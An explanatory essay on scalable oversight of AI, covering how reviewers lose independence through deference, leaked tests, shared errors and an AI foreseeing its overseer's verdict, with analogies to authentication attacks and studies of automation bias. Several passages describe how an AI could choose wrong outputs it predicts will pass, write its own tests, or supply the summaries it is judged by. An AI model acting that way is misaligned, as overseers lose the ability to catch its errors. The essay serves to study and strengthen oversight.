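# Keeping an overseer's judgment independent of the AI being checked

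## What makes a check independent of what it checks?

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deciding whether to accept what it produces, such as an answer, a computer program or a proposed action. That decision rests on a check, and a check can run exactly as planned and still protect nobody. Suppose a caller tells a colleague that an access code is 4471, then asks a company's help desk to unlock the account. The clerk asks that colleague for the code, hears "4471" and unlocks the account. The clerk has learned only what the caller told the colleague, so an impostor with an invented code would have got through the same way. Checking the code against the company's own file would have stopped the impostor.

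Hospitals have the same problem. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, reported on 298 nurses observed at work in children's wards. The nurses carried out the required second check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Far more often the second nurse was "primed", meaning the first nurse had already given away the answer. Primed checks brought no significant benefit. With so few independent checks, it is hard to tell how much better they would do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, describe the wider evidence on double-checking as mixed, and note that in some settings nurses carry out the required check for only about half of doses.

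### Who checks an AI, and with what knowledge

An overseer here is the person, model or fixed procedure that decides whether to accept an AI's output. A judge is an overseer in an experiment or a training run that gives a verdict on an answer or an argument. Verdicts given in training shape the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In training on AI feedback, a model rates the answers, often using a written list of principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes such principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment. People still write them, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, conclude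 that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

The volume of AI work strains human overseers' judgement. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an AI agent. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, with other AI systems helping to oversee the agent in between.

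The harder problem is that the overseer may not know enough to judge the AI's answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent got 49 right. The organisers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of older physics tests, has to sort every apparent mistake by a model into one of three categories: the model erred, the grader failed to recognise a correct answer, or the question or answer key was defective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people who rate a model's answers during training can make similar mistakes, because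 they may mark down a correct answer that they cannot follow and reward a wrong one that looks convincing.

"Scalable oversight" is the task of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a dependency trap in this task: people want AI most where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need expert judgment to know whether the AI is reliable there. Most proposed remedies are still being tested in the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Legislators, meanwhile, have assumed that oversight can work. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to enable people to interpret the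 output correctly, override it and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Legislators have postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027.

### The worth of a check

What the clerk lacked can be put as a number. Take the chance that the check accepts a claim if the claim is true, and divide it by the chance that the check accepts it if the claim is false and the claimant does its best to pass:

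worth of a check = P(accept, if true) ÷ P(accept, if false and the claimant tries to pass)

Statisticians call this quotient a likelihood ratio. Asking the colleague has a worth of 1, because honest callers and impostors pass equally often. If the clerk instead looks up a four-digit code on file, honest callers remember theirs 95% of the time, and an impostor gets one guess, the worth is 0.95 divided by 0.0001, or 9,500. Both numbers in the fraction matter. *Soundness* is a limit on how often a false claim can pass, whatever the claimant does, and *completeness* is a guarantee of how often a true claim, honestly presented, does pass. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a cross-disciplinary seminar on human oversight, sets much the same two requirements for people, who should step in when the output is wrong and trust the system when it works.

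Multiplying the odds that a claim is true before a check by the check's likelihood ratio gives the odds after the check accepts it. Suppose 10% of an AI's answers are wrong, so the odds that any one answer is right are 9 to 1. An independent reviewer who passes 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, so acceptance raises the odds to about 43 to 1. Of 1,000 answers, the reviewer accepts 855 right ones and 20 wrong ones, which lowers the share of wrong answers from 10% to 2.3%.

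Now suppose the same reviewer develops a habit of *deference*, which means accepting the AI's answer because the AI gave it. The reviewer defers on 75% of the answers, chosen without regard to whether they are right, and honestly reviews the rest. The reviewer then passes 80% of wrong answers (the 75% accepted through deference, plus a fifth of the remaining 25%), and 8.3% of accepted answers are wrong. If the reviewer defers on every answer, 10% of accepted answers are wrong, the same as with no review.

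| Answers on which the reviewer defers | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Worth of the check | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 60% | 1.63 | 6.4% |
| 75% | 98.8% | 80% | 1.23 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The column for right answers shows why deference is easy to miss. As the reviewer defers more, fewer good answers bounce, work moves faster, and anyone who counts complaints about wrongly rejected answers will see an improvement. Something like this pattern turns up in real data. When Shi and colleagues gave human raters three candidate answers from a model, with reasons, the raters' accuracy rose on questions that the model itself got right. On questions that the model got wrong it fell to 20.6%, against 36.7% for raters without the help. Overall accuracy hardly moved. (The comparison is observational,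 so it does not prove that the help caused the drop.)

Deferring to an AI can make a person's answers more accurate. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning a language model. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better on average by copying it every time. But someone who copies the model catches none of its mistakes, so copying is worthless as a check even when it improves accuracy.

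### When agreement counts as evidence

Philosophers had worked out much of this before the question came up for AI. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should weigh two experts who agree, and took the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let X be the guru's belief in some hypothesis H, and Y a follower's. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

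[P(X if H) × P(Y if X and H)] ÷ [P(X if not H) × P(Y if X and not H)]

The factors with X alone measure how much evidence the guru's opinion provides. A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so both of the follower's factors equal 1 and cancel. The follower's opinion therefore adds no evidence, and neither would the opinions of a thousand such followers.

Goldman also considers a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, but just as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. The factors still cancel, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In AI oversight, a reviewer's rejections are likewise informative only if they fall more often on the wrong answers. A reviewer who rejects one AI answer in five at random provides no information about which answers are wrong, though an organisation might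 cite those rejections as proof of independent thinking.

On this account, a second person's agreement can count as evidence in two ways. They may reach the belief without relying on the first person at all, for example by witnessing the event themselves or running a separate experiment. Or they may rely on the first person's reasons, as long as they test those reasons against objections and could have ended up disagreeing. The physicists who found errors in their own solutions did the second. The AI's answer prompted them to recheck their calculations, but the calculations could have shown that the AI was wrong. So an overseer can know what the AI said and still judge independently. Independence is the degree to which a verdict depends on the truth by a route that the checked system does not control.

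Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind the argument, that non-independent opinions add no weight, is not generally true, and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. An exception might arise when followers choose their guru with care, because the size of the following is then some evidence that the guru is reliable. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe a related result for measuring instruments. Two different devices that agree usually confirm a hypothesis better than one device used twice. But if nobody knows whether the device works at all, repeated readings can show that it is not producing mere noise, and this gain is sometimes larger than the gain from using a second device.

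These exceptions are real, but they do little to help the deferring reviewer, because they provide evidence about how reliable a source is overall. In the worked example, the AI is already known to be right 90% of the time. The reviewer's job was to find out which answers make up the other 10%, and even well-founded trust in the AI can't identify them.

### Four routes of dependence

A check on an AI can lose its independence in four ways: the overseer may get its answer from the AI, the AI may predict the overseer's judgment, the test may leak, or the overseer and the AI may make the same errors. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish similar sources of dependence between two doctors who give the same diagnosis: shared test results, direct communication and shared training. Doctors are not trying to get past each other, but an AI in training adapts to whatever judges it, so a list for AI oversight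 must also include prediction and leaks.

The help desk is a case of a *supplied answer*. An answer can also be supplied without anyone telling the overseer what to think, if everything the overseer can consult comes from the AI. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bibliography entry whose authors, title, journal and year all look complete. The entry would look the same whether or not the cited paper existed, so a checker who reads only the citing paper must return the same verdict in both cases. Adding ten more checkers with the same text doesn't help, because somebody has to search the literature. Li and colleagues cite a count from early 2026 in which about one biomedical paper in 277 referred to a work that does not exist. A judge who hears an AI argue for its own answer is in a similar position, and one proposed remedy is debate, in which two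 AIs argue against each other.

A *predicted overseer* may have private information and work with care, but the AI can foresee the verdict and choose its output accordingly. Suppose the independent reviewer from earlier, who passes 20% of wrong answers, is checking an AI that has five different wrong answers available. The reviewer would pass each with a 20% chance regardless of the others, and the AI can tell in advance which will pass. The chance that at least one gets through is 67%, and the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises from 2.3% to 7.3%, even though the reviewer is as careful as before. The definition of a check's worth includes a claimant who tries to pass because an error rate measured on honest mistakes can be far too low for such a claimant.

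An overseer can tell only some cases apart and must treat the rest alike. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a system can pass every test the overseer is able to grade if it draws at least the same distinctions and knows which ones the overseer draws, provided that each question has some acceptable reply. The theorem shows that a passing strategy exists, not that a given system can find it. Training can find one even if nothing in the process intends deception. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, optimising against a reward model for too long can produce nonsense that still scores highly, so engineers add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human raters prefer fluent and agreeable answers, so training on their approval can reward the qualities that make them less watchful, unless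 someone audits the approval against an independent measure.

A *leaked test* can lead people to a false conclusion even if all the AI's answers are correct. A test question is meant to support a claim such as "this model can solve problems of this kind", but a model that met the question and its answer during training can pass without that ability. To prevent this, Chandra and colleagues asked for problems whose solutions nobody could look up, and asked the contributors not to publish them soon. They still could not rule out a leak, because some of the experts had used AI tools while working out the problems.

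That leaves *shared errors*, where the overseer hasn't seen the AI's answer and the AI knows nothing about the overseer, but both make the same mistake. Two reviewers who each pass 20% of wrong answers will together pass only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation that is 0 when two parties' errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. Two AI models from different companies scored 0.60, and pairs of a human and a model scored 0.41. By these figures, people are the more independent check, but their errors still overlap with the AI's, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone. Adding more AI judges may not help much. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that consensus among a model's own answers can reinforce a wrong answer that was popular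 at the start, and that errors can carry over between judges from different model families. In Mahran's terms, a new monitor improves oversight only if it can distinguish two cases that all the existing monitors confuse.

A high rate of agreement between an AI and its overseer could result from any of these routes, or from a good AI and a good overseer both usually being right, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

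### Predictable checks that still work

A good check need not be secret or surprising. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its code can be public, so an AI can run it many times in advance and learn exactly what it will accept. The AI also supplies everything the checker reads. These would be serious weaknesses by the standards of the last few pages, but a proof checker is still among the best overseers there are, because a false statement has no proof that passes (assuming the rules are consistent and the program has no bugs). Knowing how the checker works can only help the AI find a genuine proof. Similarly, when someone claims to have factored a large number, everybody knows the test will be to multiply the factors together, but knowing this doesn't help anyone pass off wrong factors.

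This fits the theorem about predicted overseers, which holds only where each question has an acceptable reply. A proof checker has no acceptable reply for a false statement, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio stays close to zero however hard the claimant tries.

So a check can be useful for either of two reasons. It may add independent information, as the clerk's file, the literature search and a second calculation do. Or it may be hard for a false claim to pass, either because logic rules it out, as with proofs, or because finding a false claim that passes would take too much work. Predictability ruins a check that relies on the claimant not knowing what will pass, but does little harm if nothing false can pass.

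Formal verification gives guarantees relative to a specification, as Li and colleagues point out, but even a proof checker cannot establish whether the specification matches what people wanted. An AI that proves a subtly different theorem from the one requested will pass. Somebody who knows what was meant has to read the theorem statement, and that reader can be primed or misled like any other reviewer. Most of what people ask of AI has no formal statement. An essay, a medical opinion or a research plan can be wrong and still persuade, so the overseer has to rely much more heavily on independent information.

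## How do security systems stop an impostor from foreseeing or borrowing the answer?

The help desk would catch a caller with an invented access code by checking it against its own file. But anyone who overhears an honest caller give the code can repeat it the next day, and it will match the file even though the wrong person is giving it. Designers of security systems have dealt with this kind of failure for decades. Their work is useful for AI oversight because they assume from the start that the claimant may be trying to cheat.

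Authentication means confirming that someone is who they claim to be, usually by having them show that they control a secret such as a password or a key. The better methods use a *challenge*, a question that the checker chooses and the other party must answer. *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996) classes passwords as weak authentication and challenge-response methods as strong.

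### Old answers and foreseeable questions

*Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) describes a car key that always sends the same radio signal. A thief can record the signal and play it back later (a *replay* attack). Encrypting the signal doesn't help, because the thief can play a recording without understanding it. One fix is for the key to send the current date and time, encrypted, which the car compares with its own clock. But every key then needs an accurate clock, and people usually don't want the bother of keeping clocks synchronised.

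Challenge and response does the job without a clock:

1. The driver presses the button, and the key sends a request to unlock.
2. The car picks a new random number, the challenge, and sends it to the key.
3. The key encrypts that number with a secret it shares with the car and returns the result. The car unlocks if the result is correct.

A thief who records all this has the answer to a number that the car is very unlikely to pick again.

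The car's numbers also need to be hard to predict. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-63B-4, sets the current rules for logging in to US government services. It points out that a number that never repeats can still be predictable. Suppose the car counts upwards and last used 1002. Old recordings are useless, but a dishonest parking attendant who has the key for a minute can send it the next number, 1003, record the response and use the recording to take the car that night.

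An attacker who can't foresee the answer can still guess. For the six-digit codes that many services send to a phone, the guidelines allow at most 100 wrong attempts in a row, which gives the attacker about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly. Sending a new code must not reset the count, or the attacker could keep requesting codes until a guess succeeded.

Some questions are weak because the answer is already available elsewhere. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services to prompt people for security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose a password. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, a set of notes to the previous edition of their guidelines, explains that the answers are often "private but not secret". A relative may know them, and people give the same answers to many websites, so a leak from one exposes the others. The answers are also hard to store safely,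 because a service has to accept "Central High" from someone who first wrote "Central High School". Evaluators who keep AI test sets secret are trying to avoid much the same problem of answers being available elsewhere.

### Answers borrowed from someone else

Even a random challenge fails if the attacker can get somebody else to answer it. In a *reflection* attack, the attacker gets the checker to answer its own challenge. For example, a fighter aircraft might send a random number to an unknown bomber and expect it back encrypted with a key that all friendly aircraft share. An enemy bomber doesn't have the key, but it can send the same number back as if it were challenging the fighter. The fighter's equipment automatically encrypts the number and replies. The bomber then returns that reply as its own, and the fighter wrongly identifies the bomber as a friend.

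The remedy is to include in each response who is answering, in which role and in which exchange. If the fighter's reply includes its own call sign, the bomber can't pass the reply off as coming from another aircraft. For computer networks, MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack patterns, recommends the related measures of making the party that wants access respond before the exchange continues, and combining both sides' challenges with the shared secret in that response. Small differences in design can determine whether the method is secure. *Limitations of challenge-response entity authentication* presents an attack on two basic versions of the method, along with a simple change that prevents it, and finds one of three further variants completely insecure.

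*Relay* attacks are harder to stop, because the legitimate party answers the actual question. The mathematician John Conway illustrated this with chess. A beginner plays two grandmasters by post, taking Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the beginner either beats one of them or draws with both, without knowing anything about chess.

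A fake bank website can work the same way. The customer types a name and password into the fake site, and its operator enters them at the real bank. The bank sends a random code to the customer's phone, the customer types it into the fake site, and the operator passes it on. The operator is now in the account, even though the code was new, nobody guessed it, and it came from the customer's phone.

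Temoshok and colleagues call a login method phishing-resistant only if it keeps valid responses from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Codes that people type in by hand don't qualify, because nothing ties them to a particular session. Their guidelines accept two methods that provide this tie.

With *channel binding*, the customer's device signs its response together with an identifier for the encrypted connection it is using. A relay involves two connections with different identifiers, one from the customer to the fake site and one from the fake site to the bank. The bank therefore receives a genuine signature for the wrong connection and rejects it. With *verifier name binding*, the response depends on the website's name, so a response made for the fake site's address fails at the bank's. Temoshok and colleagues consider channel binding more secure because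 it works even if an attacker has obtained a certificate in the bank's name. Services at the highest of the guidelines' three levels of assurance must use a phishing-resistant method, and those at the middle level must offer one.

Car thieves can also relay signals, with one standing near the house where the key is and another beside the car. To prevent this, the car and key would need to establish that they are close together, for example by timing the key's reply. If the thieves carry the signal an extra 100 metres each way, the reply arrives at least two-thirds of a microsecond late, because no signal travels faster than light.

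Impostors can also borrow a face, by using a photograph or a mask. The guidelines require that a face or fingerprint system wrongly match no more than 1 in 10,000 impostors who don't try to imitate anyone. It should also fail to recognise the real user less than 5% of the time. By the measure in the previous section, such a check has a worth of at least 9,500. Against impostors who use a fake, the recommended limit is an acceptance rate below 7%, so the worth of the same check could be as low as about 14. The difference comes entirely from whether the impostor tries to imitate the user. Partly for this reason, Temoshok and colleagues allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device.

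### Checking through a second channel

An *out-of-band* check uses a separate route to the person, such as a phone call to confirm an email. Suppose a company's accounts department receives an email that appears to come from a supplier, with new bank details and a telephone number to ring for confirmation. If the email is fraudulent, the fraudster will answer that number and confirm the details. The attacker has chosen the second channel, so the department needs to ring a number that was on file before the email arrived.

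A registered phone number only helps if an attacker can't change it first. Temoshok and colleagues therefore treat changing the number like adding a new key to the account, with the same precautions. They also insist that one kind of proof must not be enough to obtain another. For example, a password alone must not be enough to get new backup codes, since an attacker who had the password could then pass both checks.

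Even an old number may reach the wrong person, because attackers sometimes persuade a phone company to transfer a customer's number to them. The guidelines still permit codes sent over the phone network, but as a "restricted" method. Services that use it must offer an alternative and should check for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card. The guidelines ban sending codes by email, because someone may need only a password to read it.

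The change most relevant to human review of AI is that NIST's current guidelines no longer accept an older kind of login check. The login screen and the user's phone each displayed a code, and the user compared the two and pressed a button to approve. NIST described this as less effective in its notes to the previous edition, because it depended on people making the comparison. Attackers had also learned to send one request after another until the user approved one to make them stop. Users must now transfer the code from one device to the other. Picking it from a short list isn't enough, because they could guess.

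The approve button has the same flaw as the nurses' primed checks. People can approve a request without looking at it, whereas copying a code requires them to read it. An organisation could apply this to AI review by asking reviewers to enter a figure they could get only by doing the calculation themselves. This would show that they did that calculation, but not that they read the rest of the answer carefully.

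### Why the order of events matters

The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a scheme that lets a claimant prove they know a secret number without revealing it. The scheme shows what an impostor gains by foreseeing a challenge. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones are enough to show how it works.

All the multiplication here is modulo 23, which means that we divide each result by 23 and keep the remainder. The successive powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. Because the cycle has eleven steps, exponents work modulo 11. The claimant's secret is x = 7, and the public key is y = 2^7 = 13. With numbers this small anyone could find the secret by trying all eleven powers, but at full size nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to do it. One round goes as follows:

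1. The claimant picks a random number r from 0 to 10 and sends R = 2^r.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge e from 0 to 10 and sends it.
3. The claimant sends s = r + e·x, modulo 11.
4. The verifier accepts if 2^s equals R·13^e, modulo 23.

Suppose the claimant picks r = 6, and so sends R = 18. If the challenge is e = 3, the response is 6 + 3·7 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11. The verifier calculates 2^5 and 18·13^3, finds that both equal 9 modulo 23, and accepts. An honest claimant always passes, because 2^(r + e·x) equals 2^r·(2^x)^e.

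Suppose an impostor doesn't know the secret but has found out that the challenge will be 3. The impostor works backwards, choosing the response s = 5 first and then looking for the R that makes the equation true. Since 2^5 leaves 9 and 13^3 leaves 12, R must give 9 when multiplied by 12, so the impostor picks R = 18. The impostor sends 18, receives the expected 3, replies with 5 and passes.

These are the same three numbers the honest claimant produced, so someone who later reads a record of the exchange can't tell which of the two took part. The only difference is that the impostor knew the challenge before sending R.

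An impostor who can't foresee the challenge, and who has sent R = 18 and prepared the response 5, passes only if the verifier happens to pick 3. If the impostor could also answer the challenge 4, the correct response would be 1. Raising the challenge by one adds the secret x to the response, so x must be 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Anyone who can answer two challenges for the same R can therefore calculate the secret, so an impostor who can't calculate it can prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges.

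In the terms of the previous section, the scheme has perfect completeness and an impostor's chance of 1 in 11, so one round has a worth of 11. Six rounds with a new challenge each time would cut the chance to about 1 in 1.8 million, and real systems get a similar effect by using a much larger range of challenges. If the impostor foresees every challenge, the worth is 1 however many rounds there are. Even a randomly chosen e fails if the verifier sends it before receiving R, because the impostor can then work backwards and pass every time.

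### Questions to put to an oversight scheme

These failures suggest asking, for any check on an AI, who chose the challenge, when the AI learned it, and which channel the answer came through.

An AI that writes both a program and its tests chooses its own challenge. If the program passes, we learn that it agrees with the tests, which may well happen even if both rest on the same misunderstanding of the task. A person gets better evidence by writing a few tests without looking at the AI's.

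When an overseer can check only a sample of the work, it matters when the sample is chosen. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 50. If the reviewer picks the 50 at random after receiving all the answers, the sample has about a 79% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If the AI can predict which 50 the reviewer will pick, it can take care over those and neglect the rest, and the chance may fall to zero. Randomised checks of long arguments also rely on the choice being unpredictable. An audit log needs to record when the AI received each question as well as what it answered, because the answers may look identical whether or not the AI knew the questions in advance, as with Schnorr's three numbers.

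An overseer who verifies an AI agent's work by reading the agent's own summary is like someone who checks a suspicious email by calling the phone number in it. The overseer needs records that the agent could not have written or altered. A human can also relay an AI's answer. If an organisation asks an outside expert for a second opinion, and the expert pastes the question into the same AI and sends back its reply, the organisation will see two matching answers that appear to come from two sources. The expert may not think of this as cheating. To prevent it, the organisation has to control, or at least ask about, the tools the expert uses, since the reply may not show where it came from.

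The comparison with authentication is limited because authentication has a known right answer. Temoshok and colleagues describe challenge and response as a process in which the verifier can check the reply independently, for instance by repeating the calculation with its own copy of the secret. An overseer of an AI often has nothing to compare the reply with. In the sampling example, a perfect reviewer would catch at least one wrong answer 79% of the time. For the reviewer from the previous section, who passes 20% of wrong answers, the figure would be about 71%. A reviewer who can't tell right from wrong in that subject would do no better than chance, however unpredictable the sample.

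Unexpected questions are also less of an obstacle for an AI than for Schnorr's impostor. The impostor's limit of 1 in 11 comes from a proof that anyone who could answer more than one challenge could work out the secret. No comparable proof covers follow-up questions about a medical opinion or a research plan. An AI that has given a wrong answer may be able to improvise a plausible defence whatever the overseer asks.

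Authentication establishes who is speaking but not whether what they say is true. A bank can correctly identify a customer and still receive a false loan application from them. An AI's overseer usually knows which system produced an answer and wants to know whether the answer is right. Fresh challenges and separate channels can stop the AI from controlling how the overseer checks the answer, but the overseer still needs some way to check it.

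## What happens to a reviewer's judgment after seeing the AI's answer?

Many reviewers see the AI's answer before they start work. Forensic laboratories faced a similar problem long before language models. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). An FBI examiner ran a computer search through the prints of tens of millions of people, compared the closest candidates with the image, and decided that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed.

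All four were wrong. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General at the US Department of Justice (DOJ), reports that the laboratory named Mayfield on 19 March and the FBI arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police reported that the print came from an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield left custody the next day.

At the time, FBI examiners who verified a fingerprint match knew that a colleague had already declared one. A panel of outside experts called the later examinations "tainted" by that knowledge, but the review's chapter on causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, finds too little evidence that the verification procedure produced the error. The official verifier had declined an interview and left no notes, but witnesses said that he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before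 deciding and that a colleague's opinion would not have swayed him. The unit chief, who looked at the prints after him, admitted that his respect for the other two examiners had biased his review.

The investigators also gave weight to the court's expert, who had no reason to fear contradicting the FBI. But he knew the FBI's conclusion before he checked it. He later described how "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" because of eight matching details.

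The prints themselves are firmer evidence that seeing a candidate answer biased how the examiners read the Madrid print. The original examiner had charted 15 details that it seemed to share with Mayfield's finger. Ten were real features of Daoud's finger, which happened to look unusually like Mayfield's. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous in the Madrid print, and none was among the seven features the examiner had marked before he saw Mayfield's prints. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards, using Mayfield's print to interpret unclear parts of the Madrid print.

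The laboratory's unit chief said that since 2001 he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The lack of disputes could have meant that examiners were careful or that verifiers always agreed, so the laboratory could not use it to detect a problem.

### Experts given misleading information

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested how much contextual information can change an expert's judgment. For each of five experienced fingerprint examiners, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier. They showed the examiner that pair again, without revealing where it came from, and falsely said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the well-known Mayfield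 case. They told the examiners to ignore this story and judge the prints. Only one examiner still called the pair a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The experiment had only five participants. It also had no control group that saw their old pairs without hearing a story, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway. Still, it suggests that misleading information can make a reviewer too ready to reject as well as too ready to accept.

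*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested the effect of wrong advice that appeared to come from an AI. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the researchers presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

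| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

With right suggestions, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that tested them only on those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. The difference appeared when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half right. (The figures don't show how they would have done with no suggestion at all.)

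More recently, Shi and colleagues' raters showed the same pattern, doing worse with a language model's help on questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect.

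### Questioning a model that is usually right

The experiments by Recchia and colleagues are the most relevant to AI oversight because their participants knew the model was fallible and had time to question it. In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was correct, talked with the model for as long as they liked, and then revised their estimate. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly one of each participant's four wrong. Before talking with the model, half the participants also read two arguments it had written, one for each answer, a setup that resembles a one-round debate.

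| | Conversation only | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (the model alone: 75%) | 69% | 73% |
| Typical growth in the odds given to the model's answer | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

People who only talked with the model did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also read both arguments came close to matching it, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved. The arguments made people move less towards the model's answer. They were also associated with higher accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this association in an analysis they had not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

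The arguments worsened people's Brier scores, which measure how far their stated probabilities were from the truth. Recchia and colleagues explain that the conversation-only group trusted the model more, and the model was right three times in four, so high confidence usually improved their scores. The result might reverse with a less reliable model. Someone can therefore get a good calibration score by deferring to a good model, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

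The published counts allow a rough estimate of how well participants told the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and participants ended up right on 72 of these (37.5%), fewer than expected from tossing a coin. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model got right. If we count every other outcome as going along with the model's error, they accepted about 82% of right answers and 62.5% of wrong ones. Dividing the first rate by the second puts the worth of their check at about 1.3, close to the worked example of a reviewer who defers on three answers in four.

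Even the 72 successes overstate what questioning achieved. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. Another 12 came from slips, outside knowledge or conversations that produced nothing useful. In the other 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together information from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is skilled at deception or that is mistaken but consistent.

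In a more encouraging earlier experiment, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people talking with a model beat both the model and unaided people, and suggested that cross-examination had helped. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. People who sent no messages did best, and each extra message was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of a correct answer.

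Long conversations may not have caused the errors, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. But the pattern fits a simple strategy, which is to answer when you know the answer and otherwise copy the model. A team that does this can beat both of its members without anyone detecting a single error by judging the model's reasoning. It works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. (The transcripts of a second task, with questions about long stories, showed no such pattern. Participants had only five minutes per story, so they could seldom have known the answer themselves.)

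### Research that increases confidence in a wrong answer

Participants in the first study had no outside source to check the model against, but those in Recchia and colleagues' second study could use the internet. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in Britain $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and revised their probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

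The lists did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would have steered a non-expert towards the correct answer.

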